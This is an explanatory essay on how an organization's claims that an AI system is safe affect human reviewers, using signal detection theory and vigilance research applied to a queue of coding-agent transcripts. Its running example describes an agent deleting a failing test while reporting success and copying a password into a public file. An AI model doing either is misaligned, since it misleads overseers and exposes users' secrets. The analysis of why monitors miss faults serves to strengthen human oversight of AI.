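# How an organization's stated confidence in an AI model affects the vigilance of its human reviewers

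## Human reviewers of AI systems and what it means to call a system safe

Organizations that build or use AI systems employ reviewers to check what those systems write and do. A reviewer might read the logs of a coding agent (a language-model program that edits files and runs commands on its own), grade a chatbot's answers, or decide whether a colleague's worry about a model deserves an investigation. Reviewers look for faults, which are outputs or actions they are supposed to flag.

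The same organizations tell their reviewers, for example, that the system's error rate is under 1%, that it passed an audit, or that it no longer needs a second check. Psychologists have studied since the 1940s why people who watch for rare events miss them. There is less research on how claims of safety affect vigilance. The question matters more as companies and lawmakers come to rely on human review (the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems), because the reviewers who hear these claims are also responsible for noticing when the system is unsafe.

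Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as a deliberate activity that organizations usually spread over several roles, with an operator watching individual outputs, a domain expert handling borderline cases, and developers looking at the system's behaviour over weeks.

### A queue of 10,000 transcripts

Suppose a company runs a coding agent and puts 10,000 of its transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent did, into a review queue. In 500 of them, the agent did something wrong, such as deleting a failing test and reporting success, or copying a password into a public file. The true fault rate is therefore 5%, but nobody at the company knows that yet.

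A *monitor* reads the transcripts and flags those that look faulty. A *labeler* grades them as sound or faulty, and the company uses the grades to train the next version of the agent or to evaluate the current one. *Escalation staff* receive the monitor's flags and decide which to investigate and which to close. The labeler's mistakes have the most far-reaching effects. If the labeler misses 200 of the 500 faults and grades no sound transcripts as faulty, the company will compute a fault rate of 3% and may give that figure to next quarter's monitors as a fact about the agent.

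Real pipelines can be far bigger. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's automated screening covered tens of millions of records of coding agents used inside the company over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, many because staff had deliberately provoked the model as a test, and people from two teams reviewed them. No conversation outside these tests reached the highest severity level. OpenAI also said the screening had caught everything employees reported separately. This suggests that the screening works well on faults people notice, but it doesn't show whether the software and the employees both missed others.

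If the monitor flags 600 transcripts in the example queue, 400 faulty and 200 sound, its catch rate is 400 out of 500 faulty transcripts, or 80%. The other 100 faulty transcripts are misses. The 200 flagged sound transcripts are false alarms, about 2% of the 9,500 sound transcripts. Escalation staff see only the 600 flagged transcripts, so the misses never reach them.

Now suppose the catch rate drops to 60%. The drop alone does not reveal what changed in the monitor's work, as the table shows.

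| How the monitor works | Faults caught (of 500) | Faults missed | False alarms (of 9,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 400 | 100 | 200 |
| Wants more evidence before flagging | 300 | 200 | about 42 |
| Skips a random quarter of the transcripts | 300 | 200 | 150 |
| Reads everything, but tells faulty from sound less well | 300 | 200 | 200 |

Signal detection theory provides the terms for these differences. It treats every item as presenting some amount of evidence of a fault. The *threshold* is how much evidence the reviewer needs before flagging an item. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from faulty items and the average from sound ones, measured in standard deviations. (The figure of 42 assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for both.) In the table, d′ is about 2.9 for the original monitor and the one with the higher threshold,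 and about 2.3 for the less sensitive monitor. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. Much of the older research on watchkeeping reported only detections. *Beyond detection rate* criticizes this practice because it hides changes in the readiness to respond.

In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of experiments, Klein and Feltmate (2025) point out that someone who stops attending for part of a watch catches fewer targets and raises fewer false alarms. They add that this pattern is hard to distinguish in the data from a higher threshold combined with lower sensitivity. A claim that an AI system is safe could plausibly reduce a reviewer's attention, raise their threshold or lower their sensitivity.

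### How an organization conveys confidence

The simplest statement of confidence is a number, such as "under 1% errors." A reviewer given that figure would expect fewer than 5 errors in a queue of 500 items, but wouldn't know what counted as an error, which tasks the rate covers, or when it was last measured.

Adjectives and product names also convey confidence, and they give people even less to check. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) discusses Tesla's "Full Self-Driving Capability", which at the time was still a driver-assistance feature that needed a supervising driver. US regulators linked at least 13 fatal crashes involving the company's Autopilot software to foreseeable misuse by drivers. It is hard to say how much the names contributed. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote in 2016 of missing motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls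 with Autopilot on. The smooth ride had made him comfortable, and he can hardly have been misled by the branding.

Organizations also express confidence in documents such as audit reports, safety assessments and operating manuals. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems with similar automatic functions, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, training relied on rote drills, and the system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In 2003 Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, which killed three people. In some of these incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and a human operator confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. The Navy staffed AEGIS with several qualified sailors to identify each contact, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment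 for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning.

Scepticism did not make the Navy safe. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew had reported a military one descending. The comparison between the two services is suggestive at best, because they differ in many other ways. The manual also dates from three years after the shootdown, so it is not evidence of what that crew had read.

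Staffing decisions are the least explicit way for an organization to call a system safe. When a manager removes the second checker or raises the quota from 12 transcripts an hour to 30, reviewers can infer that the system is considered safe, even though nobody has said so. The higher quota also cuts the time for each transcript from five minutes to two, so a monitor who believes nothing new about the agent will probably catch less. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a widely used review of the psychology, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Workload and time pressure can change the behaviour without changing the attitude. A fall in the catch rate after a quota rise is therefore weak evidence that reviewers inferred the system was safe.

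The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that organizations tend to assume both that a system will perform reliably and that its human operators will catch whatever goes wrong. Management then feels safe because there are reviewers, and its confidence leads the reviewers to relax.

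### Four ways to miss the same fault

If the monitor passes the faulty transcript with the deleted test as sound, the mistake could have any of several different causes, and researchers have separate names for most of them.

The monitor may have checked less because of what the company said. This influence can begin before the monitor has read any transcripts. Lee and See noted that people form an initial level of trust from reputation, gossip and formal roles. For example, we trust an engineer we have never met because of the training and regulation behind the job title. They also observed that very little research had tested whether such organizational influences affect trust in machines.

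*Automation complacency* usually develops through working with a system. For example, a reviewer who has read 3,000 transcripts, nearly all of them fine, may start to skim. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency as monitoring an automated system less often than one should, with failures as a result. Skimming therefore counts as complacency only if the situation called for closer monitoring. Experiments tend to find complacency with highly reliable systems, and the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) finds that it occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

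Complacency is also different from a trusting attitude. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which the automation's reliability was constant. People who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency caught 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low caught 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using.

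*Automation bias* occurs only when there is a suggestion on the screen, as when the company's screening software stamps the transcript "no issue found" and the monitor accepts the stamp and stops looking. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the same behaviour in doctors and adds that the effect is reportedly strongest when the machine labels a case normal, which is the advice that leads a reviewer to miss something. EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside AI-generated ratings, and their accuracy dropped significantly where the AI's rating was wrong. According to the 2010 review, training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and bias and complacency are overlapping products of where people direct their attention. A claim that the screening software is 99% accurate might well make the monitor more likely to accept each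 stamp.

In the remaining case, the transcript came up in the third hour of the shift and the monitor's mind had wandered, which has nothing to do with trust. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* traces research on such lapses to 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth had people watch for rare irregular jumps of a clock hand, and they detected fewer as time passed. Klein and Feltmate report a robust decline after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

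The decline can also set in sooner. In an 18-minute task described in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, sensitivity fell between the first and last blocks by a standardized 1.09 without feedback and by 0.40 with it. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) lists possible causes, including depleted attention, failing executive control, and an ongoing judgement about whether the task is worth the effort. If the last explanation is at least partly right, a claim of safety could speed the decline by making the task seem less worthwhile, though this is conjecture.

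Timing helps a review team's manager tell these causes apart. If the catch rate falls towards the end of every shift, waning attention is the likely cause. If it falls at all hours of the day in the week a reassuring memo arrives, the likely cause is the memo. A concentration of misses among items the software had marked as clean suggests automation bias. Complacency is harder to isolate because it builds up over the same months in which the company is probably issuing assurances.

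### When checking less is the right response

A true claim about an agent's fault rate is useful to reviewers deciding how carefully to check. At five minutes a transcript, the whole queue takes about 833 hours. Reviewers who catch 80% of faults will find about one every two hours if the fault rate is 5%, and about one every ten hours if it is 1%. If the rate really is 1%, the company might reasonably move some of those hours to other work, and a reviewer who checks less closely in response to the claim is behaving sensibly.

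A claim about a system's fault rate causes harm when it doesn't match the transcripts under review. Suppose a monitor is told the rate is "under 1%" and reads a random half of 10,000 transcripts. If the true rate is 1%, about 50 faults go unread, and if it is 5%, about 250 do. Lee and See call this a failure of *calibration*, in which trust exceeds what the system can do.

A claim can also become outdated, for example if the company measures the agent in March and changes the underlying model in June but leaves the March figure in the training slides. Lee and See use the term high *temporal specificity* for trust that follows such changes, and a reviewer's trust cannot be very specific in this way without up-to-date figures.

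The hardest case is a claim that is true on average. Suppose the agent produces a million transcripts a month and 8,000 are faulty, so "under 1% errors" is correct. But reviewers seldom get a random sample. If software selects the 10,000 most suspicious transcripts and 500 of those are faulty, the reviewers face a fault rate about six times the overall rate. The same problem arises when a system is good at most tasks and poor at a few. Lee and See use the term *functional specificity* for trust that distinguishes between the tasks. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* gives a medical example. A diagnostic system with a good record is given a kind of case that was missing from its training data and confidently reports a low risk of cancer. A busy clinician, who has learned that the system is usually right, stops considering alternatives.

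Telling reviewers to distrust everything also has drawbacks. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. In the example queue, an overly suspicious monitor who flags one sound transcript in ten sends the escalation staff 950 false alarms. Even if the monitor also flags all 500 real faults, they make up only about a third of the flagged transcripts.

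## How a stated fault rate changes the threshold for raising a flag

A monitor who flags one in ten fault-free transcripts may be just as good at detecting faults as a colleague who flags almost none. They have different thresholds for raising a flag, which should depend partly on how common they think faults are. A company can change that belief by announcing a fault rate, and signal detection theory gives a way to calculate the effect on the share of faults caught.

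### Two overlapping curves

Suppose a monitor scored each transcript by how suspicious it looks. Most sound transcripts would score low, but some would score high because the agent did something odd for a good reason. Faulty transcripts would score higher on average, though a few would look ordinary. The scores form two overlapping bell curves. By convention, the curve for sound transcripts peaks at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the curve for faulty transcripts has the same width and peaks at d′. The monitor flags every transcript that scores above the threshold x, so the catch rate is the share of the faulty curve above x, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the sound curve above x.

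Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces the idea to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 treated the felt heaviness of a weight as a noisy measurement. On this view, a monitor who misses a fault does so because the transcript looked sound at the time, not because they were guessing.

Because the curves overlap, no threshold can eliminate both false alarms (flagging sound transcripts) and misses (passing faulty ones). The best threshold minimizes the total expected harm from both. The monitor should therefore flag a transcript when the odds that it is faulty exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the monitor should flag at any odds above 1 to 20.

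A monitor who believes the fault rate is p starts each transcript with odds of p/(1 − p). Reading it multiplies those odds by the height of the faulty curve at the transcript's score, divided by the height of the sound curve there. For these two curves that ratio is e^(d′x − d′²/2). The best threshold is the score at which the odds just reach the cost ratio:

x = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

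The first term is the point halfway between the two peaks, which is the best threshold when faults are as common as sound items and both errors are equally bad. The second term raises the threshold when faults are rare and lowers it when misses are worse than false alarms.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies a fuller version of β to people who check AI-assisted writing for unsupported statements. It adds the value of a correct flag to the penalty for a miss, and the value of a correct pass to the penalty for a false alarm. A manager therefore lowers monitors' best threshold by praising them for finding faults, and raises it by rewarding them for clearing sound transcripts.

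### One monitor, two stated rates

Suppose a monitor with a d′ of 2.5 reviews the queue of 10,000 transcripts, 5% of which are faulty. The table shows what happens if the monitor fully believes the company's figure and sets the threshold by the formula.

| Cost of a miss | Fault rate the monitor believes | Threshold x | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Faults caught (of 500) | False alarms (of 9,500) |
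|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 5% | 2.43 | 53% | 0.8% | 264 | 72 |
| Same as a false alarm | 0.5% | 3.37 | 19% | 0.04% | 96 | 4 |
| 20 times a false alarm | 5% | 1.23 | 90% | 11% | 449 | 1,040 |
| 20 times a false alarm | 0.5% | 2.17 | 63% | 1.5% | 315 | 143 |

The monitor's ability to tell faults from non-faults is the same in every row. When a missed fault and a false alarm are equally bad, a monitor who believes the fault rate is 0.5% instead of 5% misses 168 faults they would otherwise have caught.

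Escalation staff would have trouble noticing the change. The share of flags they receive that are correct rises from 79% in the first row to 96% in the second, so the monitor seems to have improved. Overall accuracy drops only from 96.9% to 95.9%, and flagging nothing would still give 95%, because most transcripts are sound. The monitor passes nearly all of these sound transcripts in both rows.

When a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the monitor who knows the true fault rate makes errors as harmful as about 2,060 false alarms. The misinformed monitor's errors are as harmful as about 3,850, but escalation staff receive only 458 flags instead of 1,489, so a company that looked only at their workload would see an improvement.

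The damage from a wrong figure also depends on how obvious the faults are, because the formula divides ln(β) by d′. Suppose misses and false alarms are equally bad, and the monitor's believed fault rate drops from 5% to 0.5%. For glaring faults with a d′ of 4, the catch rate falls from 90% to 75%. For subtle faults with a d′ of 1.5, it falls from 11% to 0.3%.

An organization can produce the same effect without mentioning a fault rate, by persuading monitors that another safeguard will stop anything they miss. Monitors may then consider a miss as bad as 2 false alarms rather than 20. If they believe the fault rate is 5%, their catch rate falls from 90% to 64%. A tenfold understatement of the fault rate lowers it by almost exactly the same amount, because the two beliefs have nearly the same effect in the formula.

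### How far people actually move

Few people set thresholds by formula. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that operators who work with automated alarms and diagnoses shift their threshold towards whatever the machine indicates, but by less than the optimal amount. A monitor who moved only half the distance between the thresholds in the table would still go from catching 53% to about 35% when misses and false alarms are equally bad, or from 90% to about 79% when misses are worse.

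Most evidence on fault rates comes from experiments that make targets rare but don't necessarily tell participants how rare. In *Signal Probability and Vigilance* (Baddeley and Colquhoun, 1969), separate groups did a 40-minute visual task in which the probability of a signal was 2%, 6%, 18%, 24% or 36%. When signals were more common, people detected a larger share of them and also made more false reports. Because both rates rose together, Baddeley and Colquhoun concluded that signal probability had affected people's threshold for reporting a signal, not their ability to tell signals from non-signals.

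In experiments published in 1964 and 1967, the same two psychologists gave people practice sessions with either frequent or rare signals to change what they expected before the watch began. Those who practised with frequent signals and then met rare ones showed a steeper decline during the watch, probably because they started with a low threshold and raised it as they found out how rare signals were. So when a reviewer's catch rate falls over a shift, some of what looks like fatigue may be the reviewer adjusting to how rare faults are in the queue.

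A transcript stays on the screen, whereas signals in a vigilance task can disappear before anyone notices them. But even when the material stays in view, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* restates these figures. If those searchers were unbiased at 50%, their d′ was about 3, and under the formula their threshold should have risen by about 1.6 standard deviations. The extra misses correspond to a rise of about 0.95, assuming that sensitivity stayed the same.

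Haste may be a simpler explanation for some of these misses. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that they can correct many of the resulting misses if they get the chance. A reviewer who can reopen a transcript after passing it might therefore miss fewer faults than the laboratory figures suggest.

The effect is well established. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low rate of targets (1% to 30%) and a middling one (40% to 60%). The threshold was 1.80 standardized units higher at the low rate (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). These units are based on the spread in participants' thresholds, not on the evidence scale. Sensitivity differed by 0.13, which was not statistically significant.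 Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices, and larger gaps between the two rates went with larger shifts in the threshold.

The true average is probably somewhat below 1.80. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift was also larger in studies that gave feedback after every trial, and few reviewers get such feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which the threshold moved the other way. People who sorted ambiguous items one at a time, without feedback, counted more borderline cases as members of a category when that category became rarer. A monitor looking for faults that are mostly matters of judgement might likewise start flagging trivial things as an agent improves.

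### Radiologists in the clinic and the laboratory

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) is the study closest to a working review queue. Over nine months, the researchers inserted 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. Fourteen radiologists took part, and each inserted case was read by one of them. The cases were added slowly enough that the share with cancer in the workload rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported that an inserted case seemed out of place. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where the cancer rate was 50%.

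The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. False positives were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A higher threshold in the clinic explains only part of the difference in miss rates, though the miss rates are usually taken as evidence of a moved threshold. The radiologists also seem to have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue there. If the pooled rates are treated as those of a single reader, d′, which measures that ability, is about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. These estimates are rough because there were only 50 cancers. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than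 the rate of cancer, and interruptions or fatigue in the clinic could have contributed. They doubt that motivation explains the result, since radiologists should care more about apparently real patients than about a test.

The shift was also far smaller than the formula predicts. If misses and false alarms keep the same weights, lowering the rate from 50% to 1% should move the threshold by about three standard deviations at this level of sensitivity. The radiologists' threshold, measured from the midpoint between the curves, moved by less than half a standard deviation. They may have carried their clinical habits into the laboratory, or they may have considered a missed cancer too serious to let the threshold rise very far.

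*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013) gives some support to the second explanation. Ten radiologists searched lung scans for harmless air pockets, which appeared in 40% of the images, for cancers, which appeared in 2%, and for a third kind of lesion. They missed 4.3% of the air pockets but only 1.5% of the cancers. Ten novices showed no such pattern. The radiologists knew which lesions mattered, and this seems to have affected their misses more than rarity did. But the result rests on few errors, since 1.5% of the 400 cancer images is six misses. The lesions were also easy to see, with a d′ above 4 for the radiologists, so even a sizeable change in threshold would have caused few extra misses.

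People can also miss a rare kind of target while catching the common ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, though the rarest items may also have been harder to recognize. Still, if a coding agent has an overall fault rate of 5% but copies a password into a public file only once in 5,000 runs, its monitors could be good at catching deleted tests and miss nearly all of the leaked passwords.

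### Hearing a rate and meeting it

All of these studies changed how often people encountered a target. The mammographers had learned that cancer was rare from years of practice, not from being told. A company that understates its agent's fault rate changes what reviewers are told without changing how often they encounter faults, so the prevalence effect is indirect evidence about the effect of such claims.

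Experiments with stated rates give weaker and less consistent results. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (Tai, Grange and Honey, 2026) reviews several of them. In one, a cue that targets would be extremely rare, for example 3%, lowered false alarms and raised misses even though the actual rate stayed the same, which matches the formula's result for a higher threshold. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes two more studies. Trueblood and colleagues found the prevalence effect when they told experts and novices the rate before each block of medical images, but Littlefair and colleagues found no significant change when they gave three groups of radiologists different rates for the same chest X-rays.

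Tai and colleagues tested whether instruction could override experience. Forty-eight students played firefighters who had to remove explosive cylinders from a virtual building that also held many similar-looking harmless ones. Half trained with about two explosive cylinders per building and half with about six. Before the test, the experimenters told them truthfully whether to expect far fewer, far more or a similar number. Among students tested with two, those who had trained with six removed more harmless cylinders than those who had trained with two, even though the first group had been told to expect far fewer explosive ones. Their threshold for removing a cylinder seems to have stayed at the level they learned in training.

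Participants in every group missed few hazards, so the experiment does not show whether a reassuring statement makes people overlook them. The instruction was also vague, and removing a harmless cylinder took only a little time. The experiment does suggest that a monitor who has already found dozens of faults would be slow to raise their threshold because of a memo. A new monitor has no such experience to weigh against the company's figure and is probably more influenced by it.

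### Telling a moved threshold from lost sensitivity

Langer and colleagues argue that human oversight of AI works only if people reliably detect errors, and that researchers should examine sensitivity and the readiness to report separately. They offer a research framework and do not measure how any particular claim affects reviewers. They also note that anyone measuring how well reviewers detect unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness. If a company counts a hiring tool as unfair when it recommends men more often, but a reviewer checks whether equally qualified people got equal scores, the reviewer will appear to have poor sensitivity because the two are applying different standards.

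In AI-assisted work, a threshold can also shift without showing up in accuracy figures. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares a design in which the AI recommends an answer with one built around weighing hypotheses. Participants were about equally accurate with both, but those who saw recommendations required less evidence, and domain expertise did not prevent this.

Separating the two in review data requires some items that are known to be faulty and some that are known to be sound. With z for the function that turns a share into standard deviations on a bell curve (NORM.S.INV in Excel), d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate), and the threshold measured from the sound curve is x = −z(false-alarm rate). Researchers often report c instead, which is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two curves: c = −[z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]/2. Applied to the four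 monitors introduced earlier, of whom the first caught 80% of faults and the others 60%, the formulas give these values:

| How the monitor works | d′ | x | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 2.87 | 2.03 | 0.60 |
| Wants more evidence before flagging | 2.87 | 2.62 | 1.18 |
| Skips a random quarter of the transcripts | 2.40 | 2.15 | 0.95 |
| Reads everything, but tells faulty from sound less well | 2.29 | 2.03 | 0.89 |

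In the second row, only the threshold has moved. The third row shows the ambiguity that Klein and Feltmate pointed out. A reviewer could resolve it with a log of which transcripts the monitor opened, which would show that the cause is effort rather than judgement. In the last row, c can mislead if read alone. It rises from 0.60 to 0.89 even though the monitor raises exactly as many false alarms as before, because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, and that midpoint shifted as they moved closer together.

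Small samples can also make a moved threshold look like lost sensitivity. In the earlier example, the monitor who believed the fault rate was 0.5% had a false-alarm rate of 0.04%, and would very probably raise no false alarms on 200 sound transcripts. A rate of zero has no z value, so analysts substitute a small number. Wixted gives a common correction, half an error divided by the number of items, which is 0.25% here. This gives a d′ of about 1.9, when the true value is 2.5. A manager who trusted the result might send the monitor for training that would not fix the problem. Using thousands of sound transcripts instead of hundreds would reduce this error considerably.

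Another weakness is the assumption that both curves have the same width, which Wixted notes real data often violate. Faulty transcripts may well vary more than sound ones, since they range from the blatant to the barely detectable. A d′ computed from a single pair of rates can then change when only the threshold has moved. A company can avoid this problem by asking monitors to rate each transcript from 1 (definitely sound) to 6 (definitely faulty). Each cut-off on the ratings gives a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, and plotting these pairs produces a curve, the *receiver operating characteristic*. If the ratings from before and after a reassuring memo lie on the same curve, the monitors can tell faulty from sound as well as before. If the later curve is lower, they have lost some of that ability.

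The two problems need different remedies. A monitor whose threshold has risen needs a correct fault rate for the transcripts in the queue, and a clear statement of how many false alarms the company will accept to avoid one miss. In the table above, that could bring the second monitor back to catching 80% of faults with 200 false alarms. Asking the fourth monitor to flag more readily would also restore the 80%, but with about 700 false alarms. That monitor needs training, better tools or more time on each transcript.

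Training does little about a false belief about the fault rate. Suppose a course raises a monitor's d′ from 2.5 to 3 while the company continues to claim a fault rate of 0.5%. With equal costs, the formula gives a catch rate of about 40%. An untrained colleague who knows the true rate is 5% would catch 53%.

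## How a stated fault rate changes the effort spent on each item

The threshold formula describes how a monitor who has finished a transcript decides whether it looks bad enough to flag, but the monitor also decides how carefully to read. If the agent deleted a test halfway through a long log and the monitor skipped that part, a low threshold won't help the monitor catch it. *How one block of trials influences the next* notes that searchers tend to give up sooner when targets are rare. A company that announces a low fault rate could also shorten searches, even if the queue contains as many faults as before.

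### When to stop reading

The longer a monitor looks at a faulty transcript, the likelier they are to find the fault, though each extra minute usually helps less than the one before. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how much time AI assistance really saves, borrows a formula for this from a 1946 US Navy report on search. If a fault is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

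1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. If κ is 3 minutes, a monitor finds 63% of faults within three minutes, 86% within six and 95% within nine.

How long to read depends on what a miss costs, which Lijo measures in minutes. Suppose a fault that slips through takes 300 minutes more to deal with than one the monitor catches. Reading on is worthwhile as long as each extra minute saves more than a minute of later work on average. Dividing κ by the extra cost of a miss gives the break-even fault rate, q†, which is 3/300 = 1% here. If faults are rarer than that, even the first minute of reading costs more than it saves. If they are more common, the best reading time for a monitor who believes the fault rate is q is

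V = κ × ln(q/q†)

At a fault rate of 5%, this comes to 4.8 minutes. The monitor then catches 80% of the faults, as the original monitor did in the earlier example.

Before the monitor starts, 5% of transcripts contain a fault. After V minutes on each, the share that contain a fault the monitor hasn't found is 5% × e^(−V/κ), and the best time to stop is when this share has fallen to q†, or 1%. A monitor who believes the fault rate is 2.5% stops after 2.7 minutes, thinking that 1% of transcripts still contain a missed fault. The real share is 2%, because the true fault rate is twice what the monitor believed. A monitor who believes the fault rate is 1/m of the true rate lets through m times as many faults as one who knows the true rate, provided they still read the transcripts at all.

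The table applies this to the queue of 10,000 transcripts with 500 faults. The last column adds reading time to the penalty for missed faults and shows how far the total exceeds that of a monitor who knows the true rate.

| Fault rate the monitor believes | Minutes per transcript | Faults missed (of 500) | Extra cost in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.7 | 20 | 405 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 50 | 97 |
| 5% (true) | 4.8 | 100 | 0 |
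| 2.5% | 2.7 | 200 | 153 |
| 1% or less | 0 | 500 | 1,195 |

Too much trust does more harm than an equal amount of distrust. A monitor who believes the fault rate is half its true value spends 2.1 minutes too little on each transcript, and one who believes it is double spends 2.1 minutes too much. Over the whole queue, either error adds up to about 347 hours. The trusting monitor saves that time but misses 100 more faults, while the distrustful monitor catches only 50 more, because most of the faults were already being found. The extra loss per transcript is κ(m − 1 − ln m), where m is the true fault rate divided by the rate the monitor believes. The loss is 6.7κ when the believed rate is ten times too low and 1.4κ when it is ten times too high. With κ at 3 minutes, that is 20 minutes per transcript against 4. The larger figure applies only when the true rate is more than ten times q†. Otherwise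 the trusting monitor stops reading, as in the last row of the table, and the loss can't grow further.

"Under 1% errors" belongs in that last row. A monitor who believed it and cared only about total cost would approve every transcript in the queue without reading it. Few employees would do this, since reading transcripts is their job, but the calculation gives them no reason to read carefully.

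In the model, if the agent's fault rate really drops from 10% to 5% and the company says so, a well-informed monitor spends 2.1 fewer minutes on each transcript but still lets a fault through in 1% of them. The number of faults that escape stays the same until the agent's rate falls below q†. Lijo calculates that to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below q†, a company needs roughly 3/q† thorough audits without a single fault, or about 300 transcripts in this example.

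These results assume that an item contains at most one fault and that nobody raises false alarms. The exact multiplication by m also depends on the exponential curve. For any curve, Lijo proves the weaker result that a reviewer who believes the fault rate is lower never does better by reading longer, and so never catches more faults.

The effect of a false fault rate depends on how the chance of finding a fault grows with reading time. A monitor who reads a log once, from top to bottom, is as likely to find the fault in the last minute as in the first, so if starting is worthwhile, finishing is too. A false rate would then make no difference unless it fell below the break-even point, where the monitor wouldn't read the log at all.

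### Radiologists who expected fewer lesions

In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011) changed only the stated rate of abnormal images. Twenty-two experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest X-rays twice, looking for lung lesions, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Fifteen of the X-rays were abnormal. The researchers told one group to expect 9 abnormal images in one reading and 15 in the other. They told a second group to expect 15 and 22, and gave a third group a figure of 15 for one reading and no figure for the other.

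*Can Prevalence Expectations Drive Radiologists' Behavior?* (2014), by Reed and a partly different team, analyzed normal and abnormal images separately. It has the same design and number of readers as the earlier paper and may draw on some of the same sessions, so the two papers are probably weaker evidence than two separate experiments would be.

Radiologists looked longer when they expected more lesions, most clearly on normal images, where there is no lesion to interrupt the search. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* (Fanshawe, 2015) compares the average times from the two papers. Radiologists who expected 9 abnormal images spent about 8 to 10 seconds on each normal one, and those who expected 22 spent 17 to 18 seconds.

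That doubling exaggerates the effect of the announcement, because no radiologist heard both 9 and 22. In the 2014 data, one group took 8.5 seconds after hearing 9 and 11.8 seconds after hearing 15, an increase of 39%. The other group took 17.0 seconds after hearing 15 and 18.3 seconds after hearing 22, an increase of 8%. The second group therefore took about five seconds longer than the first even when both had heard 15. These averages come from groups of only five and six people.

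Even a correct figure shortened the third group's search, which took 18.6 seconds when the readers had no figure and 14.5 seconds when they expected 15 abnormal images.

Fanshawe used the times to estimate how much of each X-ray the radiologists had searched. If a reader starts with a probability π that a lesion is present, and searches a share p of the places it could be without finding it, the probability falls to (1 − p)π/(1 − pπ). Fanshawe assumed that all readers stop when this probability reaches the same level, work at a constant speed and recognize any lesion they look at. Under these assumptions, the times fit a stopping level just below 20%. Readers who expected 9 abnormal images would have searched about half of the possible places, and those who expected 22 would have searched nearly all of them. The estimate compares different people, so the slower readers in the second group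 probably inflate the difference.

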